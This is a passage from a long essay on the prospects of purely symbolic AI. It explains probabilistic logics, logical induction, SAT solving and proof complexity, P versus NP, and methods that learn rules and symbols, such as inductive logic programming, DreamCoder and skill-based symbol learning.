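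The hard part is computing Z, because the number of situations grows exponentially. Two people make four situations, but 30 people make about a billion and 100 make about 10³⁰. If we don't know who shares an office with whom, even ten people make 2⁵⁵ situations, or 36 quadrillion, because there are 45 pairs to settle as well as ten possible cases of flu. Symmetry sometimes helps. If 100 people all share one office and k of them are ill, then k(100 − k) cases of the rule fail no matter who is ill, so the program can group the situations into 101 classes. But facts about individuals, such as Anna's flu shot or Bob's vacation, break up those classes. In general, exact inference is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a true/false formula true, while a SAT solver only has to find one. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Programs can estimate the answer by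 sampling situations, but sampling tends to get stuck when some rules are nearly certain, as many are.

Probabilistic logic programming, whose best-known language is ProbLog (2007), attaches probabilities to facts and keeps the rules strict. In the garage example, suppose that 20% of cars have a weak battery, that 10% independently have mud on the lights, and that either one makes the lights dim. The lights are then dim in 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, of cars. Seeing dim lights raises the probability of a weak battery from 20% to 71% (0.20/0.28). Finding mud on them lowers it to 20% again, because the mud already accounts for the dimness. An advantage of this approach is that the programmer doesn't have to write a rule making mud an exception to the battery rule, though they do have to write that mud makes lights dim.

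ProbLog typically answers such questions by compiling the program into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Computing each answer from the circuit then takes time proportional to the circuit's size, so recent research on tractable inference has concentrated on running circuits faster and making them larger. In *KLay* (2025), Jaron Maene, Vincent Derkinderen and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires rearranged circuits to suit graphics processors and reported speedups of several orders of magnitude. In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (2025), Honghua Zhang and colleagues reduced the memory and computation that circuits need and trained larger ones on text and images.

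These are real gains, but with the first, a circuit can still grow exponentially when the original rules are highly interdependent. The second kind of circuit learns its structure and numbers without any human-readable rules, so it shows that exact probabilities can scale further, not that written knowledge can. Belle and Marcus, who want to combine symbols with neural networks, think a purely expert-driven approach is unlikely to succeed on images and sound unless a neural network processes them.

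### Betting on theorems

Markov logic and ProbLog assume that a program can work out everything its rules imply. A mathematician who hasn't settled a conjecture is uncertain in another way, since the axioms already determine whether it has a proof. Ordinary probability theory can't describe this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and the laws of probability require anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 to be certain of the digit as well, even before calculating any digits.

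*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasonable belief about mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language such as that of arithmetic, including open conjectures, claims about what long computations will output, and claims about its own probabilities. It revises these probabilities day by day while a separate, slow process proves theorems. A probability of 40% works like a market price of 40 cents for a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true.

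The criterion concerns traders, which are programs that buy and sell these shares. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound, counting as possible every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit. (Polynomial time is the usual theoretical meaning of "efficient": the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.)

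Under this condition, every price in a logical inductor must eventually settle. If the price of a conjecture swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, with little at risk and no limit on its profit. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. Prices also come to reflect many patterns in what is provable long before the proofs arrive. The main theorem is that an algorithm meeting the condition exists for any process that proves theorems, and Garrabrant and colleagues construct one.

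They also call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", for reasons that are clear from how it works. It lists every possible efficient trader, adds one more to the pool each day, and looks for prices at which the whole pool can gain almost nothing. To keep the sum of their trades finite, it gives the trader in position k a weight of at most 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the first program to exploit some useful pattern is number 1,000 on the list, which would be early for a program of any sophistication. Its weight is then below 10⁻³⁰⁰, and it could win an astronomical amount before the prices had to respond. To keep each trader within its budget, the algorithm must also check the trader's holdings against every assignment of true and false that is still possible, and the number of assignments can double with each new sentence.

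A better programmer could speed up parts of this, but for any logical inductor, no computable formula gives the time you must wait before the price of a provable sentence gets close to a dollar. If there were one, you could wait that long, look at the price, and so decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which Turing and Church showed to be impossible. Philosophers have long wanted a probability function over the sentences of arithmetic that a computer can calculate and that respects the logical relations between them. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) reports a related limit, that no natural candidate meets both requirements. Logical inductors avoid this conflict by fully respecting those relations only as time goes to infinity.

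*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) later proposed a less wasteful reasoner, which runs only slightly slower than the hypotheses it compares. But it too works through a list, and in the paper's example the allowance for each hypothesis shrinks with the square of its position, so the millionth gets a trillionth of what the first gets.

Unlike the other logics, logical induction doesn't need people to supply the patterns. A person provides the language and the axioms, and the algorithm finds every regularity that an efficient program could exploit. It does this by trying every such program, which makes it far too slow to be practical. Logical induction shows that supplying knowledge is not an obstacle in principle, at least in mathematics, but it doesn't show how to find good patterns without trying nearly everything.

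### What a further advance would have to deliver

If a new logic were only more expressive, people would still have to write the knowledge down themselves, as they have with the better logics of the last four decades. A purely symbolic revival would need to get its formulas from data, without a neural network to draft them, because the strong sense of "viable" excludes that help. Since about 2005, researchers have written programs that propose formulas for Markov logic, but scoring each candidate against the data involves the same computationally demanding inference.

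The inference would also have to stay practical on a knowledge base the size of Cyc while allowing for exceptions and uncertain facts. Exact answers to every question are probably out of reach, but the system could give approximate answers with a known margin of error, or use a restricted language that is easy to compute with but still expressive enough for everyday knowledge. A convincing demonstration might start with only a garage's repair records. The program would find the link between dim lights and weak batteries, treat mud as another cause of dim lights, and drop the rule when carmakers changed the headlights. Then it would have to do the same in a few hundred other subjects without becoming too slow to use.

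An advance in inference alone would still be valuable where people have already written the formulas for other reasons, as with chip designs or spacecraft controls, and it would strengthen the case for symbolic AI as a component there. In judging whether symbolic AI could become viable in the strong sense, a forecaster should give little weight to a new formalism until its inventors report how many of its formulas a person had to write and how the running time grows with the number of formulas.

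## The hope for better proof search

Inference has already advanced enormously in one restricted language, formulas built from true/false variables. In the early 1990s, programs could solve little more than puzzles in this language, but ten years later they were checking microprocessor designs. They used no neural networks and almost no new logic, since their proofs rest on a single rule from the 1960s. This is the best precedent for hoping a breakthrough in proof search could revive symbolic AI, and it also shows where such a breakthrough would stop helping.

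### One rule

The rule is resolution, which J. Alan Robinson published in its general form in 1965. It works on clauses, which are lists of conditions where at least one must hold. Rule 1 of the garage example becomes the clause "the lights are not dim, or the battery is weak". Rule 2 becomes "the battery is not weak, or the engine turns over, or the car lacks charge". The battery can't be both weak and not weak, so at least one of the other conditions must hold. Resolution drops the two conditions about the battery and joins the rest into a new clause, "the lights are not dim, or the engine turns over, or the car lacks charge".

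To prove that the car lacks charge, a program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. The fact that the lights are dim eliminates the first condition in the joined clause, the fact that the engine will not turn over eliminates the next, and the assumption eliminates the last. That leaves the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, so the assumption was wrong.

Whenever a set of clauses is contradictory, some sequence of resolution steps leads to the empty clause. Robinson's version also covers rules about all cars, by matching "the battery of x" with "the battery of Anna's car". A single mechanical rule that could reach every proof was an exciting prospect in the 1960s, but the guarantee only means that such a sequence exists. A thousand clauses form almost half a million pairs, and every successful step adds a clause that may combine with all the others. Early provers filled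 their memory with true conclusions that didn't help complete the proof.

### Ordering a car

SAT solvers get around much of this by guessing. Suppose a carmaker offers seven options (electric motor, diesel engine, big battery, tow bar, strong axle, sunroof and roof rack) under five constraints:

1. An electric car has the big battery.
2. A car with a tow bar and the big battery has the strong axle.
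3. No car has both the big battery and the strong axle.
4. Every car is electric or diesel.
5. No car has both a sunroof and a roof rack.

Each constraint is a clause. The second, for example, amounts to "no tow bar, or no big battery, or the strong axle".

The solver starts with a *decision*, say that the car has a tow bar. This doesn't force any other choice yet. The solver then decides on a sunroof, and constraint 5 rules out the roof rack. Working out such forced values is called *unit propagation*, and it applies whenever a clause has only one condition left that could make it true. Next the solver decides that the car is electric. Constraint 1 forces the big battery and constraint 2 then forces the strong axle, but constraint 3 forbids that axle, so the solver has reached a *conflict*.

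To find the cause, the solver resolves constraints 2 and 3 on the strong axle and gets "no tow bar, or no big battery". This *learned clause* holds for every car the company can build, so the solver adds it to the list. Because the clause does not include the sunroof, the solver *backjumps* over that choice to the tow bar and cancels everything it decided or derived afterward. With a tow bar, the learned clause rules out the big battery, constraint 1 rules out the electric motor, and constraint 4 makes the car a diesel. The solver can then pick the sunroof again and finish the order.

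Learning saves almost nothing in an example this small. But suppose that diesel engines conflicted with the tow bar in the same indirect way, and that the solver set twenty irrelevant options, like the sunroof, before it reached the engine. A solver that learns would drop the tow bar after two conflicts, while one that only reverses its latest choice would run into the same two conflicts for every combination of those twenty options, about a million in all, before it dropped the tow bar.

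### From puzzles to microprocessors

The older kind of solver, which backs up one choice at a time, is known as DPLL after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, who developed it between 1960 and 1962. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that SAT is NP-complete, so a method that solved every SAT problem quickly would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. This gave researchers a reason to expect little from DPLL or any successor. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) reports that solvers of this type handled puzzles, Latin squares and random formulas in the early 1990s.

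João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah's GRASP (1996) combined conflict analysis, learned clauses and backjumping. Chaff, by Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, followed five years later and owed its speed largely to engineering. *Chaff* reports that solvers usually spent more than 90% of their time on unit propagation, much of it on clauses that could not yet force anything. A clause with ten conditions forces nothing until nine of them are false. Chaff therefore watches two conditions that are not yet false and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. The solver doesn't have to update the watches when it backtracks.

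Chaff also needs little computation to choose its next decision. It keeps a counter for each of a variable's two possible values, adds one whenever a new clause contains that value, and picks the value with the highest counter. It periodically divides all the counters by a constant, which gives older clauses less weight and so favors variables involved in recent conflicts. This method alone made Chaff about ten times faster on the hardest problems.

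Chaff solved a set of 100 microprocessor verification problems in under 1,000 seconds total. The competing solver SATO had failed to solve 32 of the first 41 when the experimenters stopped it "for lack of hope and limited compute cycles".

Chip designers could use this because questions about a circuit can be turned into SAT problems. They make one copy of the circuit's variables for each tick of the clock, add clauses that link each copy to the next, and add a final clause that requires an error to occur. If the solver finds a solution, it shows step by step how to trigger the error. If the formula has no solution, the error can't occur within that many ticks. Such formulas had tens of thousands of variables and clauses, and Fichte and colleagues report that the new solvers were up to a hundred times faster on them than anything else.

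So a method from the early 1960s became useful in industry more than thirty years later, about five years after the decisive idea arrived. A common file format, agreed in 1993, had made it easy to exchange problems and swap solvers. Developers were still slow to adopt clause learning. Only 4 of the 19 solvers in the 2002 competition used it, and many entries crashed.

### Old solvers on new machines

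Computers also became much faster in those years, which could have accounted for most of the progress. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested this by running old and new solvers on both a 1999 PC with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and a 2019 server. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas.

| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
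|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old computer averaged 94 formulas, and old solvers on the new computer averaged 80. If each team gets credit for every formula that any of its members solved, the two tie at 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. (Their later history of the field goes further and has algorithmic progress dominating, which these counts don't support.)

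New hardware and new software help more together than either does alone. Old solvers on the old computer averaged 53. New hardware alone added 27, new software alone added 41, and the two together added 138.

The test probably favors the new solvers somewhat, because the experimenters tried Glucose on several collections of formulas before choosing this one. But it doesn't measure the gain from clause learning, the breakthrough itself, because all three old solvers already used it. The experimenters also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. Knuth's plain DPLL solver solved 6 formulas on the old computer and 4 on the new one, so twenty years of faster hardware didn't help it, although simplifying the formulas first raised the second figure to 45. Knuth's clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98.

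People, and lately coding agents, are still improving solvers through many small changes found by trial and error. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The formulas change every year, so the scores don't show a trend.

The 2026 results show more clearly how much extra computation helps. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group in Karlsruhe whose solver won two of the tracks, says the best single-core solver solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The best solver on 32 cores solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the only qualified entry on 800 cores solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds. Those limits allow 5,000, 32,000 and 160,000 seconds of processor time per formula, so the last fivefold increase added one formula.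 Dividing a search among hundreds of cores is wasteful, and 200 seconds is a short time, so a longer run would do better. Still, Sutton's bitter lesson favors search because it can make use of ever more computation, and on these problems search soon stops benefiting from more.

### Short proofs that are hard to find

Proof complexity, the study of how long proofs have to be, explains part of this. When a clause-learning solver finds that a formula can't be satisfied, its learned clauses form a resolution proof, so the length of the shortest such proof limits how fast the solver can finish.

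In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some obvious truths have no short resolution proofs. If eleven pigeons fly into ten holes, at least two must share. Encoding the claim that no two share takes 110 variables, one for each pairing of pigeon and hole, and 561 clauses. A child can refute the claim by counting, which resolution has no way to do. Haken showed that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of holes, and choosing decisions more cleverly can't avoid that growth.

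Grigori Tseitin had proposed a more powerful system in the 1960s. *Extended resolution* allows a proof to introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. In 1976 Cook used it to give the pigeons a short proof. Send the eleventh pigeon away and close the tenth hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the one the eleventh pigeon has just left. Ten pigeons now sit in nine holes, still without sharing. If pᵢⱼ means that pigeon i was in hole j, the new variables are

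qᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ ∨ (pᵢ,₁₀ ∧ p₁₁,ⱼ)

and qᵢⱼ means that pigeon i is in hole j after the move. Eight more rounds leave two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. The length of the whole proof grows only as about the fourth power of the number of holes.

Extended resolution permits any abbreviation whatsoever, and nothing in it indicates that this one is worth making. Cook found it by thinking about pigeons.

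Lemmas in ordinary mathematics raise the same difficulty. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that whenever a number has it, so does the next. Proving step by step that 1,024 has the property takes 1,024 steps. A shorter proof first shows that if x has the property, so does x + 2, then uses that lemma twice to get from x to x + 4, and so on. Ten such lemmas are enough to reach 1,024, and thirty are enough to reach more than a billion.

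Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that any proof in logic that uses lemmas can be rewritten without them, a result known as cut elimination. This appealed to people who wrote theorem provers, because a search without lemmas only has to consider pieces of the statement it is trying to prove. But in 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that, for logic with "all" and "some", removing the lemmas can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows with the size of the original proof. A tower of five 2s is a number with almost 20,000 digits. A program that avoids inventing lemmas therefore cannot feasibly prove some theorems whose ordinary proofs are short.

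Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find a short proof whenever one exists, even for plain resolution. Atserias and Müller (2019) proved this in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*. They turn any formula F into a second formula, which states, roughly, that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length.

If some assignment satisfies F, that claim has a short refutation. The assignment makes at least one condition true in every line that follows from F, but a refutation has to end with the empty clause, which has no conditions. Checking the supposed refutation line by line therefore shows that it is invalid. If no assignment satisfies F, Atserias and Müller show that any refutation of the second formula must be exponentially long. A program that always found nearly shortest proofs would finish quickly only in the first case, so it would solve SAT by revealing whether F can be satisfied.

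Stronger proof systems don't avoid this problem. Earlier work shows that if RSA encryption is secure, no algorithm can search efficiently for proofs in a system about as powerful as extended resolution. A much weaker system, in which a proof must derive a clause again each time it uses it, does have a search method that is only moderately slow relative to the shortest proof. DPLL solvers work in that system, but its proofs can be exponentially longer than those of ordinary resolution. A stronger system can therefore shorten proofs, but it doesn't provide a way to find them, and it gives the machine more possible steps to choose from.

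All these theorems are about the worst case, and SAT solvers would never have become useful if the worst case were typical. Industrial formulas seem to have some hidden structure that solvers exploit without being explicitly programmed to. Fichte and colleagues note in their history that researchers can't yet say exactly what this structure is. Solvers do badly on some random and cryptographic formulas, which probably lack it.

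A stronger proof system can also help when someone provides a method for using it. In the pigeon problem, all the pigeons are interchangeable, so a solver can assume without loss of generality that the first one takes the first hole. The 2026 winners on one core and on 32 cores both began by running Satsuma, a program that looks for such symmetries. It detects, for example, when the rows or columns of a problem are interchangeable, and adds constraints that exclude the duplicates (Anders et al. 2026, *Satsuma*). This kind of reasoning goes beyond plain resolution. It works because people recognized a common pattern and wrote a program to find it, and they will have to write another program for the next pattern.

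### Proofs as programs

Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The Curry–Howard correspondence shows why checking can be mechanical. It treats a statement as a type of data, like "whole number" or "list of names", and a proof as a program that produces data of that type.

A proof of "A and B" is a pair consisting of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. For example, a function that swaps the two parts of a pair proves "if A and B, then B and A". Checking a proof then means checking that each function receives the right type of data, much as an ordinary compiler rejects a program that tries to multiply a name by a date.

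The correspondence also helps explain why cut elimination can make a proof so much longer. The ten lemmas that led to 1,024 are ten short functions, each calling the previous one twice. Removing the lemmas amounts to running the program and writing down everything it does, so the resulting proof can be very long because even a short program can run for a very long time.

In Lean and several other proof assistants, large and complicated parts of the software help the user find a proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks it from scratch. A bug elsewhere can cause a search to fail, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem. Only the kernel has to be right, and it is small enough for specialists to read line by line or write a second version as a check. A neural network can also propose the proof, because the kernel checks it the same way whatever its source.

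SAT solvers now have to pass a similar check. In the car example, the solver learned "no tow bar, or no big battery". To check this, a separate program assumes the opposite, a car with both, and applies unit propagation. Constraint 2 forces the strong axle and constraint 3 forbids it, so the learned clause is correct. The checker tests each learned clause this way, without guessing, until it reaches the empty one. In the 2025 competition, a solver that reported a formula unsatisfiable got credit only if a checker confirmed its proof in time.

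Some of these checkers have themselves been formally verified. *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a formally verified back end.

Checking by computer lets people trust a proof that nobody could read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used SAT solvers to show that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is colored red or blue, some three numbers of the same color satisfy a² + b² = c². The proof took up 200 terabytes and contains no idea that a mathematician could use on another problem, but a program can confirm every step.

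Codel and colleagues estimate that checking the proof takes about as long as solving the problem. The Karlsruhe group also entered a version of its solver that checked the proof while it ran, and that version did considerably worse than the ordinary one.

### If P equals NP, and if it doesn't

Atserias and Müller's theorem assumes that P and NP are different. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster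 than trying all groups of 300.

Finding a proof of limited length is also a problem in NP, because a program like Lean's kernel can check a proposed proof quickly. Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that a fast way to find such proofs would let a machine take over much of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions.

A fast method would do even more for symbolic AI. A computer can quickly check whether a given set of a hundred rules fits the garage's repair records, so finding such a set, or the smallest one, is again a problem of this kind. If P = NP and the algorithm were practical, a program could extract the rules from the records without anyone typing them in, which would remove much of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck wherever there are good data. But the same algorithm could also search for the best weights of a neural network, so symbolic AI wouldn't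 necessarily gain an advantage over neural networks.

P could also equal NP without any such benefit. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as polynomial, but it would need 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a formula with ten variables, while trying all the assignments takes 1,024. If P and NP differ, no program can solve every SAT problem quickly, but existing solvers will still work as well as they do now. Fortnow makes both points. Only a fast algorithm would change practice, and most researchers in the field, including Fortnow, think there isn't one.

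P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Ten days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent, a quantity obtained from a square table of numbers by multiplying and adding its entries in certain combinations.

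In Anthropic's version, the minimum is 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations for a table with n rows (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*), far below the roughly 2ⁿ that the best known method needs. If the constant hidden in the Ω were 1, the bound for a table with 1,024 rows would be about three million operations, or three for each entry. Quanta Magazine leaves open whether the result bears on P versus NP.

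Fortnow doesn't expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every setting of a neural network's weights. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that mathematicians eventually proved the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, which also required ruling out every denser arrangement. Given what AI proved in the autumn of 2026, the reader has a point. But a forecast of symbolic AI hardly depends on who is right, because a proof of P ≠ NP would confirm a limit that solver designers already assume.

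### Problems nobody has formalized

A much better SAT solver, or even a practical algorithm for all of NP, would mainly help chip designers, planners, mathematicians and others who already have formulas or know how to write them. Even they need skill to translate a problem into a formula. Depending on how the problem is encoded, a solver can finish in seconds or never finish, and Fichte and colleagues list finding good encodings among the field's open challenges.

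Most questions people ask today's general AI systems have no formula. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Does it apply to a skateboard, or to an ambulance? A program with the clause "skateboards are vehicles" can prove that the rule applies to skateboards, and a program with the opposite clause can prove that it doesn't. Both proofs take one step, and a proof checker will accept either. Deciding which clause to write is the difficult part, because it depends on what the rule is for, how others have interpreted it, and what would happen if the park allowed skateboards.

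Proof checking doesn't protect against a false premise, either. If the carmaker's engineers were wrong, and the big battery does fit with the strong axle, the solver will still prove that no electric car can have a tow bar, and a formally verified checker will confirm the proof even though its conclusion is false. This is a minor worry in mathematics, where everything rests on a few axioms that everyone accepts. But a garage, a hospital or a law firm works with thousands of premises, many of which are slightly wrong or out of date.

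Search also needs a test for success, such as checkmate in chess or a proof checker in mathematics. Nobody has written a comparable test for a good condolence letter or a sensible plan for a failing school. A faster search would have to optimize a substitute, such as a list of required phrases, and the resulting letter would satisfy the list but might not be good.

Engineers are formally specifying more chips, software and cloud services, partly so that solvers can check them. This is one reason Amazon's cloud division helps run the SAT competition. Each such area gives symbolic engines more uses as components. But faster proof search won't let a purely symbolic system translate ordinary language, images and records into formulas on its own unless it already has a formal way to tell good translations from bad ones.

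## The hope for programs that learn their own symbols

A prover can reason only with the concepts in its formulas, and people usually choose those concepts, such as the concept of a weak battery in a program for a garage. Since the 1980s, some researchers have tried to get programs to do this work, first by finding rules in data and then by inventing the concepts that the rules use. If this worked on a large scale, it would remove most of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

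### Learning "grandparent"

Inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton named in 1991, learns rules from facts and examples. Suppose a program has the facts that Ann is a parent of Bob and that Bob is a parent of Carol and Dave. To teach it what a grandparent is, a person adds one true example (Ann is a grandparent of Carol) and two false ones (Ann is a grandparent of Bob, and Bob is a grandparent of Carol). The program then looks for rules that, together with the facts, imply the true example and neither of the false ones.

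One common method starts from the most general rule and adds conditions. With no conditions, "X is a grandparent of Z" makes everyone a grandparent of everyone. Adding "if X is a parent of Y" still leaves both counterexamples covered, because Ann and Bob both have children. Adding "and Y is a parent of Z" excludes both counterexamples and still makes Ann a grandparent of Carol. The finished rule also makes Ann a grandparent of Dave, which nobody told the program, and it works for any other family.

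A single example was enough here because someone had already supplied "parent" and left out everything irrelevant. More serious uses have also relied on people to supply the concepts. In 1996 Ross King, Muggleton and colleagues used a program called Progol to find readable rules for which chemical compounds cause mutations. Progol worked from lists of atoms and bonds, which are concepts chemists had already developed.

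Predicate invention tries to do some of that work by machine. Suppose the facts mention only mothers and fathers. "Grandparent" then takes four rules, for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. A program that can invent predicates introduces a new relation, p, and needs only three:

1. X is p of Y if X is the mother of Y.
2. X is p of Y if X is the father of Y.
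3. X is a grandparent of Z if X is p of Y and Y is p of Z.

People call p "parent", but the program can use the relation without having a word for it. Muggleton and Wray Buntine's CIGOL (1988) found such relations by running resolution backward. It treated clauses as possible results of resolution and looked for pairs of clauses that could have produced them. Those pairs could contain a predicate that appeared nowhere in the data, and CIGOL then asked a user whether the new predicate made sense. Metagol, which Muggleton and colleagues described in 2015, has no such step, but it needs templates such as "P holds between X and Z if Q holds between X and Y and R holds between Y and Z". A template contains much less knowledge than a rule about families, though a person still has to write it.

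Unlike extended resolution, inductive logic programming at least has data for judging which new concepts are worth making.

### Libraries that shorten the search

A natural test for a new concept is how much it shortens the program, counting one unit for each conclusion and each condition. Using only "mother" and "father", "grandparent" takes four rules of three units, or 12. With a predicate p for "parent", it takes 7, including the four units that define p. Adding "great-grandparent" takes another eight rules of four units without p, for a total of 44, but only one such rule with p, for a total of 11. A predicate for "mother's father" takes three units to define and removes one unit per use, so it shortens the program only if it is used more than three times.

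Library learning applies this test to programs of all kinds. Given a set of tasks, it looks for the library L that minimizes

length(L) + Σ length(pᵢ | L)

where pᵢ is a program that solves task i, written with the library's routines. The first term keeps out routines that hardly any task needs, and the second rewards those that many tasks share.

Shorter programs are also far easier to find. If a language has 30 primitives and a solution is a chain of ten, there are 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, candidates, which would take about 19 years to test at a million per second. Suppose the system learns ten new routines that cut the solution to four steps. There are now 40⁴, or 2.56 million, candidates, and testing them takes less than three seconds. But tasks that can't use any of the new routines become harder to search. A ten-step solution still takes ten steps, with 40 options at each instead of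 30, so there are about 18 times as many candidates as before.

The best-known system of this kind is DreamCoder (2021), by Kevin Ellis and colleagues, which alternates between a "wake" phase and a "sleep" phase. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, each specified by a few examples of inputs and outputs. The sleep phase has two stages. In the first, the system compares its solutions, rewrites them in equivalent forms to expose shared pieces, and adds to the library any piece that reduces the total length. In the second, it runs random combinations of library routines and trains a neural network to predict which routines a program contains from what the program does. It also trains the network on tasks the system has already solved.

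That network is the only neural part. In the next wake phase, it estimates which routines the solution to a new task will contain, so that the search can try those first. The programs, the library and the search that tests the candidates are all symbolic.

Ellis and colleagues show how DreamCoder builds new routines from earlier ones. It built "maximum" out of simple list operations, used it to build "nth largest", and then sorted a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. Written with only the original operations, the sorting program would be 32 calls long, and they estimate that blind search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. DreamCoder also found 93% of 60 equations from physics formula sheets, starting with arithmetic and general list operations and inventing routines for vectors along the way.

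People chose DreamCoder's primitives and its tasks. The choice of tasks matters because DreamCoder can only extract a routine from tasks it has already solved. If it can't solve any task in a subject without a concept it lacks, it has no solutions to compress, so someone has to supply easier tasks that lead up to the hard ones.

Stitch (2023), by Matthew Bowers and colleagues, finds shared pieces of programs at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder, without using a neural network. LILO (2024), by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, combined Stitch with a language model that writes programs and gives each new routine a name and a description. The names improved the results because the language model used routines more effectively when their names described what they did.

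### Symbols from sensors

DreamCoder's tasks came as lists, numbers and simple drawings, whereas a robot gets camera images and joint angles. A person normally chooses which facts the robot tracks, such as whether the cupboard is open. In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez showed that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs.

Each of a robot's skills, such as opening a cupboard, has a set of situations in which it works and a set of situations it can lead to. A plan is certain to work if every situation that one skill can lead to is one in which the next skill works. The robot therefore needs symbols for exactly these sets. Konidaris and colleagues proved that such symbols are enough to evaluate any plan built from the given skills, and extended the result to skills that work only with some probability.

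The robot finds the sets by trying its skills repeatedly and training a statistical classifier on the successes and failures. A real robot built symbols this way from 3D scans, map positions and joint angles, then used them to plan. The classifiers weren't neural networks, so within one small environment this comes close to what the strong sense of "viable" requires. But people had programmed the skills, and the robot learns only the symbols its skills need, so a robot that never does anything affected by water won't learn a symbol for "wet".

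Masataro Asai and Alex Fukunaga's Latplan, also from 2018, needs no skills, only pairs of pictures from before and after a move, for instance in a sliding-tile puzzle. A neural network compresses each picture into a few dozen true/false values from which it can redraw the picture. An ordinary symbolic planner then looks for a sequence of changes that leads from the starting values to the goal, and the network turns each step back into an image. People can't tell what the individual values stand for, so they hardly qualify as symbols by Minsky's standard, which requires symbols to be human-readable.

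Language models can now do the same job with readable symbols. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. On each turn the player sees only a 64 × 64 grid of colors and a list of legal moves. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more moves than people needed on their first attempt.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, software that makes a language model work in stages. The model decides which patches of color are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program against the moves made so far, and uses it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 13% on the public games without Schema and 95% with it. Part of the gain came from retries. When a game's score was below 80, Schema replayed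 it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

Two months later the harness looked less necessary. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games whose contents are not public, as long as it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It still used symbols, writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Systems can therefore learn their own symbols from raw input, but this one is a very large neural network, which the strong sense rules out.

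### Programs on unfamiliar roads

Researchers who build systems that learn programs instead of network weights often argue that programs carry over better to new situations. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) reran some of the experiments behind this claim, including one with a simulated racing car. In the original study, a learned program drove the training track in 61 seconds and also finished two unfamiliar tracks. Neural networks drove the training track in 54 seconds but crashed on both of the others.

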